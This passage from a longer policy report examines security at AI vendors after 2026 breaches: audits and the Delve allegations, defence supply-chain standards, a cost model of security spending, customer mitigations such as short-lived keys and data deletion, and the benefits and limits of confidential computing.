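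It isn't clear that vendors would have to comply. The announcement lists baseline standards for "all AI developers" among its new measures, but its summary refers to all AI companies. A hosting firm is an AI company but may not be an AI developer, and a data vendor could argue that it is neither. The recommendations respond mainly to models that escaped from tests and to AI that designs its successors, so lawmakers may not have vendors in mind when they define who is covered.

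Newsom supports the plan, and Nick Maduros, who heads the agency, argues that safety and innovation go together. State-set standards also had earlier support from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them.

The American Enterprise Institute had argued against that approach a month before the recommendations appeared. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good objection to detailed rules about what a model may do, but it is less convincing for basic security at vendors, where two-factor authentication and prompt cancellation of old keys have been sensible for years. Even so, a security rule with fixed numbers can become outdated, as RAND's 21-day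 deadline for installing updates already has.

The proposal also faces practical obstacles. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that new California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote, and a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will largely fall to his successor and the legislature.

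SB 53 has a procedure for updates, but it is unlikely to extend the law to vendors. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could recommend a lower computing threshold, but no threshold would cover a host that trains no models of its own.

The US House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act includes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Britain already has a voluntary baseline for AI security. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives duties to "data custodians" as well as developers and the companies that operate AI systems, so it covers more of the vendor chain than the frontier laws do. The government also intended the code as the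 basis for an international standard.

A much smaller reform would copy the notification rule from privacy law. Any vendor that held another company's unreleased weights or confidential training methods would have to tell the owner within a short, fixed time after a breach. Lawmakers wouldn't need to decide which vendors count as "frontier", and the rule would burden vendors very little until something went wrong. Prompt notice would help owners cancel keys, move their remaining models and meet their own reporting deadlines, though it wouldn't keep intruders out. None of the 2026 proposals described here includes such a duty.

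## Do audits and contract clauses improve security at small firms?

Audits and contract clauses probably improve basic security at small firms, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. They probably help least when customers file the audit report without reading it, or when the vendor couldn't pay for the damage it promises to cover.

A host with 10,000 business customers can't let each of them inspect its systems, so it hires one auditor and shows them all the result, which in the United States is usually a SOC 2 report.

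### How SOC 2 works

Under SOC 2, a company writes its own list of controls, the specific steps it takes to protect its systems, and an auditor tests them. The controls have to satisfy general criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), but the company decides how. A hosting firm might write that it cancels a departing employee's access within one working day. The auditor asks who left, picks some of the names and compares the date each person left with the date their access was canceled. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that only a certified public accountant (CPA) can give the final opinion.

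A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at 6 to 18 months, though some startups choose three months. Auditors normally test samples, so they can miss occasional lapses. If 2% of a company's code changes skipped the required approval and the auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong would be 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

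In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification, because no two examinations are the same. An examination can cover up to five subjects: security, confidentiality, privacy, availability, and whether the system processes data correctly. The company chooses which systems to include, and it can leave out its suppliers' controls. A report on a host's customer-facing service might therefore not cover development machines at another company, such as those that intruders reached at Fireworks on 24 October.

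SOC 2 doesn't establish whether a skilled attacker would get in. It sets no minimum number of security staff and no cap on outgoing data, and it doesn't require a penetration test, though many companies commission one. A host that let dozens of its engineers download customers' weights would fail RAND's SL3, but it could probably get a clean SOC 2 report if it had approved each person's access and reviewed the list on schedule.

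The AICPA's draft update to its SOC 2 criteria adds points on AI governance, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The changes would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. Umesh doesn't list theft of weights among the new topics, but the ordinary access rules would cover weights if the company's examination included the systems that hold them.

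### Breached firms that had reports

Fireworks, Together AI, Hugging Face, Cursor and Notion had all advertised SOC 2 Type II reports before their data was stolen in 2026. Companies share these reports only with customers and other selected readers, so the public can't tell whether the auditors had examined the breached systems or found problems in them.

Breaches at companies with SOC 2 reports are weak evidence that audits fail. Nearly every AI company that sells to large businesses has a report, so most breached companies will have one even if the audits help a good deal. But this also means a customer can't tell whether a host is careful just by checking that it has a report.

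A control can work as written and still not prevent a theft. In the Together AI leak, the company's scanner caught the published credential only after the intruder had copied it, yet an auditor could have marked the control as effective that same week.

### The allegations against Delve

A report is also only as reliable as the audit behind it. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer, writing as "DeepDelver", accused Delve of faking much of the process. Delve's customers reportedly included Lovable and LiteLLM, the software project whose compromise led to the Mercor breach.

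The accusation rests largely on a leak. In December 2025 somebody emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports open to the public. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak. All but one contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. The 259 Type II reports had identical tests and conclusions, including the same missing word. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened.

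Companies and auditors both use templates, so shared wording isn't damning by itself. The shared conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the company had made no significant changes to its people or their roles during the audit period. Even if each company had a 90% chance of making no such changes, which is generous for startups, the chance that none of them did would be about one in 700 billion, so someone must have copied the conclusion. But these were drafts, and Delve can argue that the auditors were free to change them.

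Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told customers that human error exposed the spreadsheet and that their reports were still valid.

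By April, Kaushik had admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance, because substandard auditors probably produced some substandard reports. Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's operating chief saying that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. Accorp, one of the two audit firms that DeepDelver says handled almost all recent customers, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

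Delve has admitted the leak and conceded that its work fell short. As far as is publicly known, no court or regulator has ruled on the more serious claim that it knowingly fabricated audits.

Simplify's *Delve Technologies* reports that LiteLLM said it would switch from Delve to a competitor, Vanta, and find its own independent auditor. An honest audit might not have prevented LiteLLM's compromise, because an auditor would probably have objected to its risky build system only if the company had written a control that prohibited it.

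According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000 but came down to $6,000 for SOC 2, a second standard and a 200-hour test in which experts would try to break in. Quite a few of the employer's large customers never looked at the resulting report. Stricter ones asked for the results of the break-in test, which had never taken place, and so learned something the report had hidden. The employer lost some of those deals. DeepDelver admits that the employer had kept quiet about false answers on security questionnaires.

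The AICPA has told the accountants who review audit firms' work to look for copying. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance under which reviewers may compare about five of a firm's examinations if the firm looks risky. If the risk assessments and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. This should catch the most obvious copying. It will be less effective against an auditor who varies the wording but still accepts everything the client says without checking it, and the client, who pays the auditor, usually wants a clean report quickly.

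### Passing a standard down the defence supply chain

American defence contracting is probably the closest test of whether a customer can impose one security standard on thousands of small suppliers. Under a standard contract clause, suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of a weapon part, must meet 110 requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include two-factor authentication, encryption, activity logs, prompt repair of software flaws and a tested plan for responding to incidents. Most of this is close to RAND's SL2.

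The clause requires a contractor to include it in any subcontract that involves the protected information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. Each must report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours.

An Australian case shows why such a rule has to cover small subcontractors. In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter, from an aerospace subcontractor with around 50 employees and one IT person. Some of its internet-facing systems still used default passwords.

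American contractors had to meet the 110 requirements by the end of 2017, but for years nobody routinely checked. A company in effect promised that it complied by accepting the contract. The Defense Department's inspector general visited a small group of contractors and reported in 2019 that they did not consistently follow the rules. Some didn't enforce two-factor authentication or strong passwords. The inspector general also found that the department's contracting offices had no process to verify compliance before awarding contracts.

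From late 2020, contractors had to give the Defense Department a score for their cybersecurity. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The government's system had accepted a score that was 246 points too high, though one case can't show how common false scores were.

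The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for less sensitive information. Level 2 consists of the same 110 requirements, but for many contracts an accredited outside assessor must now check them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at state-backed attackers, and government staff do the assessment. The department plans to start making outside certification at Level 2 a general condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline.

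CMMC's flow-down rule can let a subcontractor meet a lower standard than the main contractor for the same information. If the main contractor needs Level 3, the minimum for a subcontractor that handles the protected information is only Level 2. The Defense Department evidently decided that some suppliers couldn't match their customers' security, or didn't need to.

| Official estimate for a small firm | Cost |
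|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessed, over three years | $37,196 |
| Level 2, with an outside assessor, over three years | $104,670 |
| Level 3, extra security work | $2.7 million at first, then $490,000 a year |

The Level 2 figures cover only the assessment and the annual confirmations. The department left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors should have paid for that by 2017. An AI vendor starting now would have to pay for both, and the omitted part may well be larger. The assessment alone would cost the imaginary data vendor about $35,000 a year, or $233 for each of its 150 permanent employees. A ten-person startup would pay about $3,500 per employee. Most funded companies could afford this, but Level 3 would be a serious burden for both the vendor and the startup.

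### Did breaches fall?

No public study seems to compare breaches at defence suppliers before and after the 110 requirements. Such a study would be hard to do well, because a supplier that installs proper monitoring will find intrusions it would have missed, so its reported breaches could rise as its security improves. Outside certification is also too new to have produced useful results.

The evidence on the payment card standard, which has existed since 2004, is only a little better. Verizon, whose investigators work on card breaches, said for years that none of the companies it examined had been fully compliant when they were breached. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because investigators look much harder after a breach than an auditor does beforehand and can nearly always find some unmet requirement. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, two months before thieves began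 to steal 40 million card numbers from it. The thieves got in with credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor.

Companies also let their controls lapse. Verizon found that the share of companies still fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. An annual audit is therefore a poor guide to a company's security during the rest of the year, especially if the company doubles in size between audits.

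The most encouraging figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government and built on five basic controls, such as prompt updates and limits on administrator rights. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to join the scheme, so the controls can't account for all of the difference. Even if they account for a third of it, they are good value, since the basic certificate costs a very small firm a few hundred pounds.

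Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared data across states and years and estimated that state laws requiring companies to disclose breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. No similar study exists for audits of AI vendors, so the case for compulsory minimum security standards has to rest on the kinds of failure that basic controls prevent.

### Why a vendor spends too little

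Fireworks kept some of Notion's data despite a contractual promise to keep none of it. If such a clause works at all, it works by penalizing the vendor for breaking it, since the clause itself doesn't delete any data.

A standard model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002) shows why this matters. A company chooses how much to spend on security, z, so as to minimise

z + S(z)L

where S(z) is the chance of a breach after that spending and L is what a breach would cost the company. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The company should stop at the point where another dollar would save it exactly a dollar in expected losses. Losses that fall on customers don't appear in L unless somebody makes the vendor pay them.

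In an example with invented numbers, a vendor that spends nothing on security has a 20% chance of a breach each year. Spending z million dollars lowers that chance to S(z) = 0.2/(1 + 10z), so the first $100,000 halves it. If a breach causes L million dollars in losses, the best level of spending is (√(2L) − 1)/10 million dollars. A breach would cost the vendor $2 million in repairs and lost business, of the kind Mercor suffered when Meta paused its work, and would cost the vendor's customers another $48 million.

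| What the vendor pays after a breach | L | Its best yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Yearly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own losses | $2 million | $100,000 | 10% | $5.1 million |
| Its own losses plus $6 million to customers | $8 million | $300,000 | 5% | $2.8 million |
| Everybody's losses | $50 million | $900,000 | 2% | $1.9 million |

The last column adds the vendor's spending to the expected losses of the vendor and its customers. Without liability, the vendor saves $800,000 a year on security, but the vendor and its customers are together $3.2 million worse off. If the vendor counts only its own spending and losses, $100,000 is the right amount to spend.

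The middle row represents a common kind of contract, in which the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees and its customers together pay $6 million a year. In this example, even that modest liability produces more than two thirds of the possible gain. A small customer that can't negotiate unlimited damages may therefore still benefit from a cap large enough to matter to the vendor.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for two broad families of risk curves in their model, the optimal security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Later work found curves that break this limit, but it holds for many plausible ones. It would be wasteful to demand every available control from a vendor that holds little of value, or to make it spend like a frontier developer.

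The model fits real startups imperfectly. Nobody at a two-year-old company knows S(z), how its chance of a breach changes with security spending. Founders may also care less about a breach three years from now if they think the company will probably have failed or been sold by then. Both make underinvestment more likely than the table suggests, although a founder who has just watched a competitor lose Meta's business may overestimate the risk for a while.

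Until October 2015, American banks usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Card networks then shifted that loss to shops that couldn't read chip cards, and most shops bought chip readers over the next few years. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at the shops that had upgraded. The chips stopped the fraud, though some of it moved online. The shift gave shops a reason to buy readers, because previously a shop paid for the reader while banks got most of the benefit.

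### What a startup could pay

A vendor can't pay out more than it has. A company as well funded as Fireworks could presumably compensate many customers, but most young vendors couldn't.

In 2019 the American Medical Collection Agency, a small debt collector for medical laboratories, disclosed a breach that exposed data on more than 20 million patients. Its largest customers left, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks, after spending $3.8 million, much of it on mailing notices to the people affected. State attorneys general later agreed to a $21 million penalty but suspended it because the company couldn't pay. Its customers, including Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, had to deal with the lawsuits.

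Insurance can let a small vendor pay larger claims than it could alone, and it gives the insurer a reason to check the vendor's defences. But many cyber policies exclude the lost value of stolen trade secrets, which is the main harm when somebody copies a customer's fine-tune or a grading guide. Insurers would also need a reliable way to judge AI companies. The AICPA is piloting an assurance certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If insurers used the certificate to set prices, lax audits would cost them money, so they would have more reason to want strict audits than an auditor has when the audited company pays the fee.

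Suppose the same hypothetical vendor also accepted a closed frontier model, whose theft would raise the total loss from a breach to $5 billion. With full liability and unlimited money, the vendor would do best to spend $9.9 million a year on security, which would reduce the chance of a breach to 0.2%. If it could lose at most $8 million, it would still spend $300,000 and accept a 5% chance. The expected loss would then be $250 million a year, nearly all of it borne by others. No damages clause can make the vendor bear a loss that large, so the model's owner has to either insist on the controls before sending the weights or not send them.

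## Can customers give vendors less to lose?

Customers can give vendors a lot less to lose, mostly by reducing the files and keys that vendors keep between jobs. Withholding what a vendor is currently working on is much harder. Cursor's losses in October 2026 are a useful test of the easier measures because the company has described the attacker's route in some detail.

### From Cursor's bucket to its users

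The attacker used Fireworks' key to open Cursor's bucket of agent traces. Credentials in those traces gave access to Cursor's online tools, and through them to the cache of extensions for its editor.

Cursor had already limited what it shared. The bucket was read-only, so the attacker couldn't use the key to alter the traces and poison a later model. Cursor also says the theft exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of people not using Privacy Mode. But that small sample was enough for the attacker, who needed only a few working credentials.

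A customer can replace a vendor's permanent key with temporary ones. The vendor's software proves its identity to the customer's cloud provider, which issues a key that expires after, say, an hour. The customer can also tell the provider to reject requests from outside the vendor's network, so an attacker who copied a key from a settings file couldn't use it from a computer elsewhere.

Expiry is the weaker of these two protections. At one gigabit a second, an attacker can copy 450 gigabytes in an hour, which is a lot of text. A short-lived key helps mainly when the attacker finds it late or sells it to someone else. The network rule fails if the attacker is already inside the vendor's network. When criminals ran their own job on Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, they might have been able to use customers' keys from there or request new ones. Cursor hasn't said where the requests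 to its bucket came from. It has since extended network restrictions across its service providers "where possible", and David recommends such limits for every key a vendor holds.

Customers can also remove credentials from traces before sharing them. Many services give their keys a recognisable prefix, and a long random string stands out from ordinary text, so a program can find and remove most of them. It will have more trouble with a password like "autumn-leaves". If a set of traces contained 50,000 credentials and the filter caught 99.5% of them, 250 would remain. If each of those had a 2% chance of opening something useful, an attacker would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that did. A company could reduce the danger further by leaving out its engineers' sessions, which are the most likely to contain keys to its own tools.

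Finally, the customer can set cloud storage to delete each file automatically when it reaches a certain age. Most of Cursor's traces dated from 2025, so a nine-month limit would have deleted most of them before the October break-ins. However, newer traces are more likely to contain credentials that still work, and Cursor hasn't said how old the damaging ones were. Deleting a file from the customer's bucket also doesn't delete any copies the vendor has made.

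| Measure | Link it could have cut | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Key limited to Fireworks' network | Opening the bucket | The attacker was working from inside that network |
| Key that expires within an hour | Opening the bucket | The attacker used it at once or got a new one |
| Better redaction | Getting from the traces into Cursor's tools | The filter missed one useful credential |
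| Deletion after nine months | Copying most of the traces | The useful credentials were in newer traces |
| Dividing the traces among vendors | Copying all the traces with one key | Fireworks' share contained a useful credential |
| Processing the traces in Cursor's own account | Opening the bucket, if Fireworks had no login | Fireworks' staff or software still needed a key |
| Confidential computing | Stealing the key, if only protected hardware could use it | The key was also in an ordinary settings file |
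| Zero data retention at Fireworks | None | Cursor was storing the traces itself |
| Fewer copies of weights | None | The attacker didn't need any weights |

Making the key work only from Fireworks' network looks like the best single choice. It takes little effort and would have protected the whole bucket unless the attacker was already inside Fireworks.

The later links in the attack chain were Cursor's own responsibility. Cursor ships its main app from a separate code system, which the attacker never reached. Separating the extension cache in the same way might have protected users even after the bucket and the online tools had failed.

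### What zero data retention protects

The intruders at Fireworks reached stored datasets, secrets and incomplete models. But the company found no sign that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service, which keeps neither by default. This is what we would expect if retention limits work, because intruders can't copy past prompts that a company hasn't kept.

It is still fairly weak evidence. If the intruders never reached the inference servers, they would have found no prompts there regardless of the retention setting. Stronger evidence would be a report from Fireworks that the intruders got into those servers and found nothing to take. The investigation was still going on in November, and the company's first bulletin had also reported no evidence of access to models or datasets.

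Retention limits don't protect prompts while the model is processing them. Someone who controls the server can read each prompt as it arrives, and an intruder who stays for a month can save a month of prompts, even if the host keeps its promise not to store them.

A customer also has to check which products the setting covers. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' published policies, notes that Fireworks' default of not storing prompts applies only to open models. Notion's contractual promise of no retention didn't protect the chat transcripts that Fireworks was sorting for it. If Notion had deleted each batch as soon as Fireworks sorted it, there might have been little to steal.

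Customers can keep their fine-tuning dataset themselves and send the host a small batch at a time, even though training goes through the examples over hours or days. Someone still has to keep the weights it produces. DoNews reports that after the break-ins, Fireworks suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets but left its Training SDK, a toolkit for customers who write their own training programs, running with zero retention. So some customers could apparently go on training without leaving their data with the host.

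### Uber's own environment

An intruder with a vendor's credentials can still get in when data stays in the customer's cloud account instead of going to the vendor. Uber had set up roughly this arrangement by building Fireworks a separate environment. According to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, Uber's own cloud security team managed that environment under Uber's usual procedures, but the intruder logged in with Fireworks' credentials.

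The arrangement had some value. The stolen credentials opened no other Uber systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026), and Uber could cut the connection itself once it heard about the theft. But the separate environment did little to protect the files inside it, because the provider, or anyone who stole its login, could read them from outside.

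In a stricter arrangement, the host would give the customer its fine-tuning program to run on machines in the customer's own cloud account, with outgoing connections blocked. The host's employees would have no login. When the job finished, the customer would keep the adapter and delete the working files. A credential stolen from the host would then give no access to the customer's data or adapter, though a malicious update to the host's program could still do damage inside the account.

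This takes away much of what customers pay a host for. They would have to find scarce graphics processors themselves, and they couldn't save money by sharing machines with other customers. The host's engineers couldn't log in to fix a failed job, and the host would have to hand over software it may consider its most valuable property. A bank could probably manage all this, but a ten-person startup may have chosen a host because it has nobody to do the work.

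Uber could also have shared fewer images. Oversight Institute suggests asking whether a vendor needs the original identity documents or only the text extracted from them. A model that reads licences does need images, but perhaps not everyone's. Uber hasn't said what the job was. If 5,000 licences would have been enough, sharing only those would have meant about 97% fewer people were affected. A download limit might also have helped. The intruder got in on 7 October and Uber cut the connection on 9 October, so a cap of 2,000 images a day would have limited the loss to about 6,000.

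### Fewer copies and smaller pieces

If a model is stored in six places, each with an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 11%. With two places, it is about 4%. Six copies on the same host's network share most of their risk, so deleting four of them would help much less. Reducing the number of companies and networks that hold the weights therefore matters more than reducing the number of files.

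A customer that fine-tunes a public model can send the host just the adapter, since the host can download the base model. The customer can also delete old checkpoints once a newer one works. But a popular service may need copies in several regions to answer quickly and keep running during an outage, and large-scale reinforcement learning of the kind Cursor used constantly creates new copies. For a closed model, the host needs at least one complete copy on its machines.

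Splitting a project among several vendors makes a leak more likely but each leak less useful. If a developer uses three data vendors instead of one, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one loses its part rises from 5% to about 14%. The chance that all three do is about one in 8,000. The breaches may not be independent, though, since all three vendors could use the same compromised software library, as many companies used LiteLLM.

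Splitting a project among vendors is a good way to protect an unpublished training method that can be understood only as a whole. One vendor might write the questions while another writes the rubrics from a separate brief. Splitting makes little sense for protecting passports, because each stolen passport harms its owner whether or not the thief has the others. If contractors had to register with all three vendors, splitting the project would put more copies of their documents at risk.

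### Running a model the host can't read

Confidential computing depends on keeping the key to the weights away from the host until its machine has proved what it is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips provide the protection. A typical system works like this:

1. The customer encrypts the weights, uploads the files to the host and keeps the key on its own server.
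2. The host starts a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host's administrators never hold, and computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The virtual machine asks the graphics chip for a signed report on its firmware and settings. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on checking the properties of AI models, stresses that the machine must do this before it trusts the chip.
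4. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the fingerprint. The quote also contains a random number that the customer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old quote, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine.
5. The customer's server traces the signature back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it.
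6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the graphics chip over an encrypted link.

The checks in steps 3 to 5 are called attestation, and the last part of step 5 is the key release. If an administrator at the host copies the disk, they get only encrypted files. If they add a line of code to send the weights elsewhere, the fingerprint changes and the customer's server withholds the key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that researchers had reconstructed models by monitoring the traffic between chips, so encrypting that link also helps.

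Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is safe. The host usually writes the serving software, so a customer who approves it without examining the code is mostly trusting the host. An approved program might still write prompts to an ordinary log or have a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory. Attestation also doesn't stop someone with a stolen key to the service from querying the model.

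The cost in speed depends heavily on the software.

| Hardware | Work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, tuned software | Answering prompts | About 1% to 3% |
| Nvidia B200, standard software | Answering prompts | 30% to 40% |
| Eight B200 chips | Training | 10% to 13% |
| One older Nvidia H100 | Answering prompts | 15% to 17.5% less output, with the first token 22% to 28% later |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who traced much of the 30% to 40% penalty to the extra time each command takes to reach the graphics chip. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands, the penalty fell to about 4%. A host that would otherwise need 100 chips would have to buy three more to make up for a 3% loss, or 54 more for a 35% loss.

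Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Their measurements show that output was 15.0% and 17.5% lower in confidential mode than in normal operation. They report the drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the slower, confidential speed.

Neither test examined whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, a standard check on startup software.

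### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers published two practical attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that get around the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both need a small device between a memory module and its slot. The processors they target always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. TEE.fail uses these repeated patterns to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory and exploits the overlap. A full fix requires changing the processor. A third attack that year, WireTap, listed in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), also used the memory connection to break an Intel system for protecting programs on servers.

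*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail attack can extract an Intel key used to certify that a protected machine is genuine. With that key, an attacker could probably forge an attestation quote for a machine that has no protection. The customer's server would accept the quote and send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the device there. But an attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use a compromised host to direct the customer's weights to that server. Guards at the real data centre wouldn't notice. A customer therefore needs to know whose machine it is using as well as what software is running on it. Both *TEE Anchor* and *Proof of Cloud* propose ways to add that assurance.

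*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents an attack that needs only software. It extracts the root secret that each of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors uses to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. Milan dates from 2021, and the attack doesn't show that newer chips have the same flaws. Still, an intruder who controlled a host's older machines might be able to use it remotely.

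Most intruders at AI vendors in 2026 used stolen credentials or software flaws, and confidential computing would make it much harder for such intruders to copy a model. It protects less reliably against a government that can bribe a technician or obtain the hardware and study it, and governments are among those most likely to steal closed frontier weights. Confidential computing is therefore a good way to protect a valuable commercial model at a host, but it doesn't justify sending closed frontier weights to a host with weak security.

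### What the vendor still has to see

A customer can block downloads and require the people who write its training data to work through a remote screen, but they still have to read the task and can photograph the screen. Hiding the customer's name helps a little, although an experienced grader may recognise a model from its answers.

Fine-tuning usually needs readable data too, at least inside the machine that does the training. A customer can replace the names in a contract with "Buyer" and "Seller" without much loss, but it can't remove the liability clause if the model is supposed to learn about them. Methods exist for computing on data while it stays encrypted, but they are far too slow to train a large model.

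Customers also make mistakes. Cursor acknowledged that its incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Moving more work into customers' accounts would give them more settings to get wrong, and many have less security experience than their host. Oversight Institute advises companies to list every credential that outsiders hold in their cloud systems and to practise cutting off a vendor within hours. A large customer can do this in a week or two, but a small one may never do it. Hosts could help by making the safe choice the default. If a host accepted only short-lived keys and deleted datasets after each job unless the customer opted out, even customers who never opened the security settings would have less to lose.
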